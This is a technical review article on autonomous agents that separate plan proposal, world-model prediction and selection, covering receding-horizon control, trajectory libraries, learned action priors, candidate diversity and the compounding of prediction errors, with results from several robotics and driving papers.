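# Separating Plan Generation from Action Choice in Autonomous Agents

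## The parts of the design: proposing, predicting and selecting

An autonomous agent chooses its own actions, one after another, in pursuit of a goal. Examples include warehouse robots, programs that play Go, and language models that fill in forms on websites. Many agents choose each action in a single step, using a trained network that takes in the latest camera image or text and outputs an action. Researchers call such a network an end-to-end policy. Other agents split the decision between a planner, which proposes several plans and predicts where each would lead, and a selector, which scores the predictions against the agent's goals and picks one plan to carry out.

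### States, actions and models

The usual description of an agent is a loop. At time step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The agent rarely sees the whole state. It gets an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image from which it can learn the shape of a cup but little about its weight. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a position paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, models this as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The model also includes a reward, a number that measures how good each step is. A policy is any rule that maps what the agent knows about the state to an action.

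A world model predicts the next state from a state and an action. The agent can apply it repeatedly, starting each time from the last predicted state, to get a chain of predicted states called a rollout. The number of steps in the rollout is the horizon, $H$. The proposer supplies the action sequences to try out. The proposer and the world model together make up the planner, and the selector chooses the action.

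The literature uses these words loosely. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), for instance, calls whatever chooses the actions the "planner". It still draws a useful distinction between a world model, which is descriptive because it approximates how the world responds to actions, and choosing, which is normative because it needs an objective. An engineer who keeps the two separate can use different choosers with the same world model and, when something fails, can tell whether the prediction or the objective was wrong.

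### The basic loop

With those parts in place, the whole design fits into six steps:

1. **Observe** the current state $s_t$, or estimate it from the observation.
2. **Propose** $K$ candidate plans. Plan $k$ is a sequence of $H$ actions, $a_t^{(k)}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}^{(k)}$.
3. **Predict** where each plan leads. Start at $\hat{s}_t^{(k)} = s_t$ and apply the world model $f$ repeatedly: $\hat{s}_{t+h+1}^{(k)} = f(\hat{s}_{t+h}^{(k)}, a_{t+h}^{(k)})$ for $h = 0, \dots, H-1$. The hat marks a predicted state.
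4. **Score** each rollout with a number $J^{(k)}$, often the sum of the predicted rewards along it.
5. **Select** the plan with the highest score, $k^* = \arg\max_k J^{(k)}$.
6. **Execute** the first action of plan $k^*$, or the first few, and go back to step 1.

In the last step, the agent discards most of the $H$ actions it worked out, because predictions get worse the further ahead they reach and a new observation lets the agent correct them. Control engineers call this receding-horizon control or model predictive control. Zhao (2025) notes in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that it is also common outside machine learning, in systems that must respect hard limits such as physical constraints or safety requirements.

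*MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) implements the loop almost exactly for teams of simulated agents that have to act together. A trained policy, frozen after training, draws eight candidate sequences of joint actions. A separate world model rolls each one forward, with a requested horizon of eight steps, and adds up the team reward it predicts. The system executes the first joint action of the best-scoring sequence, observes the result and starts over. To test what the scoring contributes, Zou and colleagues kept the eight candidates but chose among them at random. Across 30 benchmark settings, choosing by predicted reward brought an average relative gain of 25.6% over choosing at random. It gave a higher mean return in 23 of them, so the scores carried information about which plan was better, though not in every setting.

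A candidate plan can be made up of things other than motor commands. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, treats the choice of what to search over as the central design decision, and lists raw action sequences, subgoals (intermediate states on the way to the goal), poses and symbolic states as options. In a text environment, the candidates can be sentences. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a language-model agent that looks one step ahead. The language model selects the $K$ most promising actions from a list of permitted ones, and a world model writes out the predicted next state for each. The language model then reads every action with its predicted state and picks one action.

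Every candidate needs its own rollout, so computation grows with $K$. The text agent makes $K+2$ model calls per step, one to propose, $K$ to predict and one to select. With five candidates it makes seven calls for every one made by ReAct, a standard method in which a language model reasons and acts without looking ahead. Which part takes the most computation depends on what the builder uses for each role. In the system of Zou and colleagues, the world model is small, and scoring adds 12.1 milliseconds, or 2.5% of the combined time for generating and scoring candidates.

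### A worked example

Consider a drone that must photograph the ten piers of a bridge and land with at least 20% of its battery left. The state includes the drone's position, its remaining charge and the list of piers it has already photographed. The proposer offers three routes, and the world model predicts how each one ends:

| Route | Piers photographed | Battery left at landing |
|---|---|---|
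| A | 10 | 15% |
| B | 8 | 30% |
| C | 6 | 55% |

The selector picks the route that covers the most piers among those that meet the battery limit. Its score $J$ is the number of piers if the predicted battery is at least 20%, and minus infinity otherwise. Route A scores minus infinity, B scores 8 and C scores 6, so the drone sets off on route B. A different rule, such as a weighted sum of piers and battery, could pick a different route from the same table.

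The mission called for ten piers, and route B covers eight. There may be a fourth route that covers all ten and lands with 22% left, but the selector can only choose from the proposed plans.

With a receding horizon, the drone flies only the first leg of route B, photographs two piers and checks its battery. The proposer then draws new routes from the drone's present position. If a tailwind has left the drone with more charge than the world model predicted, a route that reaches nine piers in total may now meet the battery limit. After a headwind, the new route might reach only seven. If the drone had committed to all of route B at take-off, it would have left spare charge unused with the tailwind and broken the battery limit with the headwind.

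The example also shows how the split helps locate faults. If the drone follows route B exactly, in ordinary weather, and lands with 10% battery, the world model predicted the battery level incorrectly. If it flies route C although the predictions in the table were correct, the selector's rule is at fault. If a ten-pier route with enough battery existed but was not on the list, the proposer failed to generate it.

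### Where the cut falls

Proposing, predicting and selecting are roles, and one piece of software can fill more than one of them. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a robot can use one model for the functions that lead from observation to action, or divide them among several learned and hand-engineered components.

In the drone example, the world model is part of the proposer. The selector receives a table of outcomes, so it needs no knowledge of flight or batteries. It could be a few lines of code or a person reading the table on a screen.

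Other designs use the world model in the selector. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) pairs a world model with a vision-language-action model (VLA), an end-to-end robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. The VLA proposes a few sensible actions, and the robot carries out the one the world model ranks highest. A world model cannot generate actions by itself, so without the VLA it depends on a search such as the cross-entropy method, which tests hundreds or thousands of sampled sequences, most of them irrelevant to the task. When the VLA proposed the actions, success on a subset of seven tasks stopped improving beyond sixteen candidates.

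The system of Zou and colleagues also belongs in this group, and its world model predicts rewards as well as states. This is convenient, but it makes the diagnosis from the drone example harder. The reward estimate depends on the predicted next state, so a bad ranking can come from a wrong prediction or from a wrong valuation of a correct one, and the final score can't be used to tell which.

The text agent in *Beyond State Consistency* uses one language model both to propose and to select, in separate calls, with the world model making its predictions in between. If the language model misreads the task when it proposes, it may well misread it in the same way when it selects.

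In the most integrated designs, called world action models, a single network produces both actions and predictions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* distinguishes cascaded systems, which predict future states first and derive actions from them, from systems that model both jointly. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 can be set up to generate video, simulate the effects of given actions, or act as a policy that outputs actions along with predictions of the resulting images. These systems have no selector unless someone samples several outputs and scores them, because predicting the result of one action does not compare it with alternatives.

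### Planning at the moment of action and planning in advance

An agent can also make heavy use of a world model without comparing plans when it acts. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes two styles of planning, using terms from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Decision-time planning computes one action for the current state. The agent uses the model to simulate what could follow from that state, estimates the value of its options, acts, and usually discards the estimates. Background planning uses simulated experience to improve a stored value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state or an action. The agent does this for many states well before it reaches them, so when it acts, it only has to query the stored function.

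The drone that compares routes A, B and C at the bridge plans at decision time. A drone plans in the background if it practises beforehand on thousands of simulated bridges and then follows its trained network's output at the real one. Zhao's example of decision-time planning is MuZero, a game-playing program that searches a tree of simulated futures at every move. For background planning, Zhao cites Dyna, from 1991, and the more recent Dreamer, which use their models to train the agent and then act without using them. Background planning takes less computation while the agent is acting, but it cannot adjust on the spot to a situation that training did not cover.

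Whether decision-time or background planning performs better depends on the setting. Alver and Precup found that decision-time planning did worse in the classical versions, which store values and models as tables. A classical decision-time planner improves its existing policy only once, while a background planner keeps improving its policy until it stops changing. In the modern versions, decision-time planning did as well or better, both when the agent learned its model as it went along and when it had to transfer to a new task. One reason they give is that decision-time planning can still improve on the stored policy at test time.

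Only decision-time planning has a selector of the kind in the basic loop, but its boundary depends on how planning is defined. The usual definition requires an explicit world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a broader one, under which a network trained without any world model can count as a planner if it weighs consequences internally.

### Origins

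Armies separated proposing, predicting and selecting long before computer programs were designed that way. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a study of how to simulate soldiers' decisions, describes the procedure in US Army doctrine. After analysing the mission and the terrain, the staff develops several courses of action, typically three. It then wargames each one against the enemy's likely moves, through one action, one reaction and one counteraction, and scores the outcome on criteria the commander has set. The commander picks the highest-rated course. In the terms used for agents, the courses of action are candidate plans, the wargames are short-horizon rollouts, and the commander's choice is an argmax over the scores.

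Real staffs, however, tend to develop one option in depth and turn to another only if the first proves infeasible, according to a review of hundreds of studies and reports cited by the National Research Council. When planners do produce three courses of action, they sometimes call them the "best", the "look-alike" and the "throw-away", which leaves a selector little to choose between. The review does not regard developing one option at a time as necessarily bad, since some researchers think experienced people normally decide this way. They recognise the situation and act, much as an end-to-end policy does.

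Soar is an early version of the split in artificial intelligence. It is a cognitive architecture, a fixed framework for building many kinds of agents, and dates from the early 1980s. Its design rests on the hypothesis that all deliberate, goal-directed behaviour consists of selecting operators, which are internal or external actions, and applying them to a state. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains that separate rules propose, evaluate and apply operators. If the task is to build a tower of blocks, one rule proposes moving each clear block to the table, and another may reject any move that would take apart the tower so far. A fixed procedure then uses these preferences to choose an operator.

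Soar usually uses its preferences to select an operator without predicting anything. It plans at decision time only when its stored knowledge is not enough to single out an operator, which Laird calls an impasse. Soar then opens a separate workspace in which the agent can use internal models to predict the result of each tied operator. Once the agent has found the best one, a learning mechanism called chunking compiles the reasoning into a new rule, so the agent can make the same choice immediately next time. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) later took Soar's cycle of proposal, evaluation and choice as a model for agents built on language models.

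The best-known recent statement of the design is by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which previewed his proposal in a February 2022 blog post, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (Meta AI, 2022). His design has six modules. An actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module reduces each prediction to a single number for the agent's discomfort, which the agent tries to keep low. Training cannot change the hard-wired part of the cost module, but the other part, the critic, learns to predict future costs. The remaining modules handle perception, short-term memory and configuring the system for the task at hand. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) compare this process to model predictive control, except that the agent learns its world model.

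LeCun's version differs from the basic loop in that the actor can use the predicted cost to revise its proposal. Because every module is differentiable, the system can calculate how a small change to an action would change that cost, and the actor can adjust its proposal until the cost stops falling. Proposing and selecting therefore run together, even though they have separate modules. In the Army process, by contrast, the staff finishes three plans before someone else judges them.

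## How candidate plans are generated

The proposer limits how well the agent can do. In the drone example, no route on the list covered all ten piers with enough battery left. Proposers differ mainly in how much information about the task they use to generate candidates, before the world model rolls them out. Random sampling uses almost none, while a language model can use a full written description of the task.

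### Random action sequences

The simplest proposer needs only the length of the plan and the range of each action. It draws every action at random, usually from a Gaussian distribution, and outputs $K$ sequences. It needs no training data and can in principle produce any plan.

In practice there are too many possible plans to sample thoroughly. If a robot has five meaningfully different choices at each step, there are 3,125 plans of five steps and about $3 \times 10^{17}$ of 25 steps, so a few hundred samples cover almost none of the longer ones. *SAGE* (Cheng, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested a planner of this kind, which draws 300 random sequences and then resamples around the best, on goals at different distances. In PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, the planner succeeded 89.3% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away and 4.7% when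 it was 150 steps away. Later tests in the paper, described below, suggest that random sampling accounts for only part of that drop.

Drawing each action independently at random tends to make a robot arm jitter around one spot. For some of their robot-arm tasks, Cheng and colleagues instead used a random walk, which adds up small random changes so that successive actions are similar.

### A fixed library of trajectories

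Cars move in fewer ways than robot arms, and engineers can list most of those ways in advance. In *Hydra-MDP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) sampled 700,000 four-second trajectories from a database of recorded driving, grouped similar ones with K-means clustering, and kept the centre of each group. This gave them a vocabulary of 4,096 or 8,192 trajectories. The proposer uses the same list in every scene, and the scoring network has to find the trajectories that fit.

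That network takes in camera and lidar data and predicts several scores for each trajectory, including its similarity to human driving, its collision risk and its progress. The planner combines the scores with a weighted formula and picks the best trajectory. A fixed list of trajectories makes the network easier to train. Li and colleagues simulated every trajectory in every training scene beforehand and used the results as training targets. The follow-up *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) notes that this is possible only if the list stays the same throughout training.

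Larger libraries work better. Doubling the library from 4,096 to 8,192 entries raised Hydra-MDP's score from 82.6 to 83.0 on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark that combines safety, comfort and progress into a mark out of 100. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, repeated the comparison over a wider range, on a newer version of the benchmark:

| Trajectories in the library | Score | Training memory |
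|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 85.02 | 9.5 GB |
| 2,048 | 85.80 | 11.5 GB |
| 4,096 | 86.33 | 15.5 GB |
| 8,192 | 86.78 | 23.3 GB |
| 16,384 | 87.35 | 38.9 GB |
| 32,768 | none | over the 48 GB limit |

Each doubling added between 0.45 and 0.78 points, and the gains had not levelled off when memory ran out. Sun, Lin and colleagues avoided this limit by splitting each trajectory into a path, which is its shape on the ground, and a speed profile. Their 1,024 paths and 256 speed profiles combine into 262,144 trajectories. The network scores paths and speeds separately, discards most of them, and scores only a few hundred combinations in full. This planner scored 90.1. When they halved both lists, which removed three quarters of the combinations, the score fell to 88.7.

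On the older version of the benchmark, the same planner scored 92.0. The best competing planner in the comparison, which generates new trajectories for each scene, scored 91.7. A dense enough library can therefore match tailored proposals, at least on average. It still fails in scenes that need a trajectory it doesn't contain, a weakness that *Drive-JEPA* (2026) treats as fundamental. Unusual manoeuvres are the most likely to be missing, because the cluster centres follow common driving. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025) describes a hybrid in which a generator adds trajectories made for the current scene to the fixed list before scoring.

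### A learned action prior

A learned action prior is a network that takes in the current situation and outputs a probability distribution over action sequences. It learns from recorded behaviour, so the candidates drawn from it resemble what a robot or demonstrator has done before. SAGE combines such a prior with subgoals and a frozen world model.

The world model turns each camera image into a latent, a compact list of numbers, and predicts how the latent changes after an action. The goal is also an image, such as one showing the T-shaped block in its target position. Cheng and colleagues leave the world model unchanged and train two more networks.

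The subgoal generator takes the recent history, the goal and the number of steps remaining, and predicts the latent that the agent should reach $\tau$ steps from now ($\tau$ is usually 15 to 25). To make a training example from a recording, Cheng and colleagues take a moment $t$, treat a later frame as the goal, and use the frame at $t+\tau$ as the correct answer.

The action prior takes the same inputs plus the predicted subgoal, and outputs a mixture of eight Gaussians over sequences of $\tau$ actions:

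$$q(a_{1:\tau}) = \sum_{m=1}^{8} \pi_m \, \mathcal{N}(\mu_m, \Sigma_m)$$

Each Gaussian can represent a different way of reaching the subgoal, such as pushing the block from the left or from the right. To draw a candidate, the program picks Gaussian $m$ with probability $\pi_m$ and samples the whole sequence from it, so that a candidate doesn't begin as one manoeuvre and end as another. Training makes the recorded actions more probable under the mixture. During training the prior receives predicted subgoals, errors included, because it will also receive predicted subgoals when the robot is running.

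At each stage, the agent predicts a subgoal, draws 300 candidate plans and scores each one by the distance between its predicted final latent and the subgoal. The agent then searches around the closest candidates, and the robot carries out all $\tau$ actions before it plans again.

With goals 150 steps away, success rose from 4.7% to 64.7% on PushT, and from 20.7% to 67.3% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a block. Cheng and colleagues also tested partial versions of the system at the same distance:

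| Candidates drawn from | Scored by distance to | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian | Final goal | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| Prior given only the final goal | Final goal | 10.7% | 41.3% |
| Prior given the subgoal | Final goal | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Random Gaussian | Subgoal | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| Prior given the subgoal | No scoring; likeliest plan executed | 16.0% | 1.3% |
| Prior given the subgoal (full SAGE) | Subgoal | 64.7% | 67.3% |

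On PushT, most of the gain came from the scoring. Random candidates did nearly as well as learned ones when the world model compared them with a nearby subgoal, and the six-point gap is within the variation between groups of test cases. This makes sense because the robot often has to circle the block before pushing it. Circling brings the block no closer to its target, so a score based on the final goal doesn't reward it. On Cube, the learned prior mattered more, adding 16 points.

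The value of ranking the candidates also varied. On full tasks from LIBERO, a more realistic set of robot-arm tasks, SAGE succeeded in 48.7% of attempts in one group of tasks and 58.0% in another, while the random-walk planner never succeeded. Executing the prior's likeliest plan without ranking gave 35% and 39%, so ranking 64 candidates added 13 to 19 percentage points and took about 50 to 65 milliseconds per decision. With a different world model on Cube, however, ranking lowered success at the longest distance, from 94% with the unranked prior to 88% with full SAGE.

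A prior also depends on the recordings it was trained on. Every test goal in these experiments came from a held-out recording of the same kind as the training data, which favours a proposer that imitates recordings. Even so, SAGE did no better than random proposals on a placing task with another robot. From 120 steps away, it succeeded in 18 of 150 attempts, and random proposals succeeded in 19.

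### Repeated sampling from one policy

An end-to-end policy can serve as a proposer if its output is partly random. Each run takes the current image and the instruction and produces one short sequence of actions. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a usable sequence remains, so different starting noise gives a different candidate. Flow matching, which many VLAs use, moves the noise towards an action along a learned path. Some VLAs output actions as discrete tokens and can vary them by sampling at a higher temperature, which selects less likely tokens more often. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) compares temperature sampling with adding random noise to the finished actions.

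A short formula gives the benefit to expect from more candidates. If each one independently succeeds with probability $p$, all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the probability that at least one succeeds, known as coverage, is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

For $p = 0.2$, coverage is 20% with one candidate, 59% with four and 97% with sixteen. To succeed, the agent also needs a selector that can identify a working plan.

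Generating more candidates can raise the success rate far less than the formula predicts. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies*, tested a VLA on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. They used an oracle selector, which tries every candidate and keeps one that works. The success rate was 54.9% with one candidate and 58.0% with sixteen, although the formula predicts practically 100% for sixteen.

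The random draws are independent once the scene is fixed, as Zhao and colleagues prove, but all the candidates share that scene and the same policy. If the network places a cup three centimetres too far to the left, all sixteen grasps may miss. Over many scenes the outcomes are therefore correlated, and one failure makes it more likely that the other candidates for that scene fail too. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove for repeated answers from a language model that such correlation always keeps coverage below the formula's value. The table compares three cases with the same average success rate of 20%:

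| Candidates | $p = 0.2$ in every scene | $p = 0.4$ in half the scenes, 0 in the rest | $p = 1$ in a fifth of the scenes, 0 in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 44% | 20% |
| 16 | 97% | 50% | 20% |

In the last column, extra candidates don't help because the policy either always succeeds or never does. More realistic cases lie in between. Bay and Yearick show that if success rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for how probabilities vary, the chance that every candidate fails shrinks as a power of $K$, much more slowly than the exponential decline in the formula.

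Slow growth in coverage could mean that the candidates are too similar, but Zhao and colleagues point out that very hard scenes or chance events during execution could produce the same curve. But they also counted how many distinct ways of doing the task worked, and found an average of only 1.10 in a set of sixteen candidates.

### Plausible and varied candidates

A policy that acts alone should produce a good action whatever random noise it starts from, but training it to do this removes alternatives that a selector could use. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, tracked this effect in diffusion policies and a VLA by running training checkpoints many times from the same starting positions. As training went on, the success rate on a single try kept rising or held steady, while the chance of at least one success in many tries peaked earlier and then sometimes fell.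 The policies became more reliable from easy starting positions but lost their small chance of success from hard ones. The checkpoint that performs best alone may therefore not be the best at proposing candidates for a selector.

The size of the effect depends on the system. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, oracle success with eight candidates peaked at 58.0% five sixths of the way through training and ended at 57.6%, so stopping at the peak would have gained only 0.4 percentage points.

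Adding noise to the finished actions easily spreads the candidates out, but it also makes them worse. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, moderate noise raised the typical distance between candidates for the same scene from 0.003 to 0.025 and cut single-try success from 54.9% to 45.6%. Adjusting the sampler can leave the candidates too similar. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a study of world action models, four sampler settings all kept the variation among candidates below 0.5% of the overall variation in actions.

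Zhao and colleagues had more success by changing the training. At each training step, their method draws eight extra actions from the policy and weights each one by how strongly the learned flow leads to it, which helps to separate real alternatives from jitter. It then adjusts the policy towards the weighted set. The spread rose to 0.021, close to the value with moderate noise, but single-try success went up slightly, to 56.4%, and oracle success with eight candidates reached 63.0%. The weighting was essential, because with equal weights the candidates spread out even more and single-try success dropped to 48.6%. The method more than triples training computation but adds none when the robot is running.

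A selector needs candidates that lead to different outcomes, and numerical spread is only a proxy for that. Two drone routes that stay two metres apart may photograph the same piers, while a difference of a few centimetres can decide whether a robot gets a key into a lock. In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 263 moments from four simulated kitchen tasks, drew eight candidates at each from a world action model, and played out every candidate twice. In 82% of these moments, all eight candidates ended the same way both times. The candidates' actions were no closer together in those moments than in the others. Their median distance was larger, 0.78 against 0.48, mainly because of one task.

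Part of this uniformity may come from the test. Each candidate controlled the robot for only 16 steps before a standard policy took over, and that policy could recover from a poor start or fail after a good one. But an agent that frequently replans works similarly, so its selector would face the same problem. Even where outcomes differed, the difference was often due to chance. One candidate succeeded both times and another failed both times in only 20 of the 263 moments, and chance alone would produce about 15 such cases.

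### Several options from a language model

A language model can generate candidate plans as text from a written goal and a description of the situation. To get several plans, a program commonly either sends the same prompt several times and relies on random sampling for variety, or asks for a list in one response, so that the model generates each option with the earlier ones in its input.

A language model that writes plans as text can propose a wide range of actions, including some that the agent can't carry out. The text agent in the previous section avoids this by choosing its candidates from a list of permitted actions, but many environments have no such list.

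The tension between plausible and varied candidates also affects repeated sampling. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) measures variety on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. It scores each answer separately on several criteria and counts two answers as different only if their scores differ, so rewording alone does not count. The share of three-answer groups with at least two different answers fell from 45.4% before reinforcement learning to 10.8% after training with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

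The untrained model's variety was of little use, however, because many of its answers scored zero on everything. The best of its 30 answers averaged 0.423, compared with 0.728 for the GRPO model. A third model, trained to write a chain of different answers in one response, reached 0.832. In separate runs, raising the sampling temperature did not let the GRPO model match the chain-trained one. The chain-trained model's variety came with a lower single-answer score, about 0.66 compared with 0.735 for GRPO. These results are for answering questions, where a wrong candidate wastes only computation, so it is unclear how well the same training would work for an agent's plans.

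## Predicting where each plan leads

A program that plays Go can compute rollouts exactly from the rules of the game. A robot usually has to learn its world model from recordings, so its predictions contain errors.

### One rollout, step by step

Latent world models like the one in SAGE have two parts, an encoder $E$ and a predictor $f$. For one candidate plan, the calculation runs as follows:

1. **Encode** the current image: $z_t = E(o_t)$.
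2. **Predict** the latent after the first action: $\hat{z}_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$.
3. **Feed the prediction back** with the second action: $\hat{z}_{t+2} = f(\hat{z}_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$.
4. **Repeat** until the plan runs out of actions, at $\hat{z}_{t+H}$.

The prediction uses no new images after the first step. If the goal is also an image, the agent encodes it as $z_g$ and prefers the plan whose $\hat{z}_{t+H}$ is closest to $z_g$.

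V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-arm model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), predicts where each plan leads. It learned from about 62 hours of robot-arm video without task or success labels. Each action is seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The robot replans after every action. In three reaching tests, in labs absent from the training video, the gripper came within 4 cm of its target.

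### How errors compound

Suppose the predictor adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, even when its input is correct. From the second step on, its input is already slightly wrong, and the prediction can stretch or shrink the existing error by some factor $c$. The total error $e_h$ after $h$ steps then obeys

$$e_{h+1} \le c\,e_h + \epsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_h \le \epsilon\,(1 + c + c^2 + \dots + c^{h-1}).$$

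Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a single latent space*, use this bound, which follows a 2018 analysis by Asadi and colleagues. Small differences in $c$ have a large effect on long rollouts:

| Factor $c$ | Largest error after 5 steps | Largest error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 $\epsilon$ | 8.8 $\epsilon$ |
| 1.0 | 5 $\epsilon$ | 20 $\epsilon$ |
| 1.2 | 7.4 $\epsilon$ | 187 $\epsilon$ |

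These are worst cases, and the actual error depends heavily on the system being predicted. A ball that rolls into a bowl ends up near the bottom even if the model gets its starting point slightly wrong, but with a pencil balanced on its tip, a similar mistake can make the model predict a fall in the wrong direction. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) varied the system, the data and the model, and found that the system's dynamics had the strongest influence on the size and shape of the error.

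Teacher forcing, the usual way of training a predictor, makes the problem worse. The network learns to predict one step at a time, always starting from the latent of a real image. In a rollout, it receives its own imperfect predictions, which differ from the inputs it saw in training.

Multi-step rollout training reduces this mismatch. The training program feeds the network's output back in for several steps, compares each prediction with the real frame for that step, and adjusts the network to reduce the combined error. The network therefore trains on slightly wrong inputs. V-JEPA 2-AC combines teacher forcing with a two-step rollout. Zhao, Yue and colleagues use longer rollouts and give step $h$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\alpha h}$, so that the amplified errors of distant steps don't dominate training.

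The benefit of training with more recursive steps levels off quickly. In *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), a video model did best with about four. Other models avoid recursion by predicting a plan's endpoint directly, which also saves time.

### Pixels or latents

A world model can also predict images, as video generators do, and a person or a vision-language model can then judge the predicted frames. But training penalises every wrong pixel, so the network has to devote capacity to details that it can't predict and that don't matter for the task, such as flickering shadows. A latent model can leave such details out.

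*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) tests this in a simple simulation where a point moves around a plane and part of each observation is noise. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, the family of latent models that includes V-JEPA 2. The latent model's advantage grew with the amount of noise and with the number of planning decisions needed to reach the goal.

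Latent prediction may have advantages besides ignoring noise. In *SkyJEPA* (2026), a latent model of a quadrotor drone added less error per step than a model that predicted the drone's physical state directly, without any pixels. The paper suggests this is because motion follows straighter paths in the latent space, which makes repeated prediction easier.

The choice of encoder matters too. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) compares world models built on six encoders and trained on the same robot recordings. Encoders designed to reproduce images gave strong pixel-level scores, but encoders that capture the content of a scene generally did better on measures of planning and control.

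*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether realistic predictions lead to good decisions, using a range of image and video generators as the world model in the same planning loop. In one task, an agent moves around a simulated building to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. A vision-language model alone identified 50.3% of the objects. Adding a generator raised this to between 55.4% and 64.8%.

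Better-looking predictions did not reliably bring more success. Zhang and colleagues measured visual quality with two networks trained to match human preferences. They also measured controllability, or how closely the predicted view matched the one the action produced, and success rose with controllability. Fine-tuning on recorded actions and views improved both measures. It raised the success rate with Wan2.1, a generator with 14 billion parameters, from 58.3% to 62.6%. SVD, about a tenth of that size, reached 61.0% after fine-tuning, which was higher than the untuned Wan2.1. However, the highest success rate came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator without fine-tuning.

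The gains were smaller when a robot arm had to handle objects. With a vision-language model proposing the actions, the best generator raised the success rate from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 attempts, and none of the untuned generators helped. Zhang and colleagues think contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of view. The gain also depended on the proposer. With a weaker one, SVD raised the success rate from 24.0% to 44.7%.

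The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that whether a model ranks options correctly is a better guide to its usefulness than pixel accuracy. A prediction error affects the choice only if it changes which candidate ranks first.

### How far ahead a prediction can guide a choice

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar of the University of Melbourne measured how far ahead latent predictions can rank plans reliably. They built world models on five frozen encoders and tested them on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer.

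Their study separates the rollout length from the target distance. The rollout length, which they write as $K$, is the horizon $H$ of the basic loop. The target distance $L$ is the number of steps an expert takes to reach the target. With $H=5$ and $L=20$, the model predicts the first 5 steps of each plan, and the selector compares them with a state that the expert reaches only after 20 steps.

The score of an action sequence $a$ is the smallest distance to the target anywhere along its rollout:

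$$J_L(a) = \min_{1 \le h \le H}\left[1 - \cos\!\left(\hat{z}_{t+h}(a),\, z_{t+L}\right)\right]$$

The cosine equals 1 when the two latents point in the same direction, so a lower score is better. Because the score takes the minimum, a plan scores well if it passes close to the target at any point, even if it then moves away.

To test whether this score identifies good actions, Alrasheed and colleagues took moments from successful expert demonstrations and compared the score of the expert's next actions with the scores of 100 random action sequences. They recorded the percentage of random sequences that scored better than the expert's, which would average 50% by chance. The plannable range is the largest tested target distance at which this percentage averages 10% or less.

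With five-step rollouts, the range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder. The expert took 16 to 53 steps to finish a task, typically about 33, so even the best encoder's range covered less than a third of a typical task. Recordings from real robot arms gave ranges of zero to five steps, although a step there lasts a different length of time.

Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but left the range at ten steps. Moving from one-step to five-step training had raised the range from five steps to ten, and training on up to twenty steps didn't extend it further. With ten times as many candidates, the robot still failed all 60 attempts on three tasks where planning had failed before.

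Only longer rollouts extended the range beyond ten steps. The table gives the percentage of random sequences that beat the expert:

| Rollout length $H$ | Target 5 steps away | Target 10 steps away | Target 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5.2% | 32.9% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 15.7% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and scored plans by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from the target. With five-step rollouts, the robot succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so better predictions would barely have improved success in this setting.

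As in the SAGE experiments, a score based on closeness doesn't reward necessary detours. Distant targets also make the candidates hard to tell apart. In one task, the best random candidate's distance was 40% below the average when the target was five steps away, but only 3% below at twenty steps. In a drawer-closing task, about three quarters of the random sequences scored better than the expert at twenty steps.

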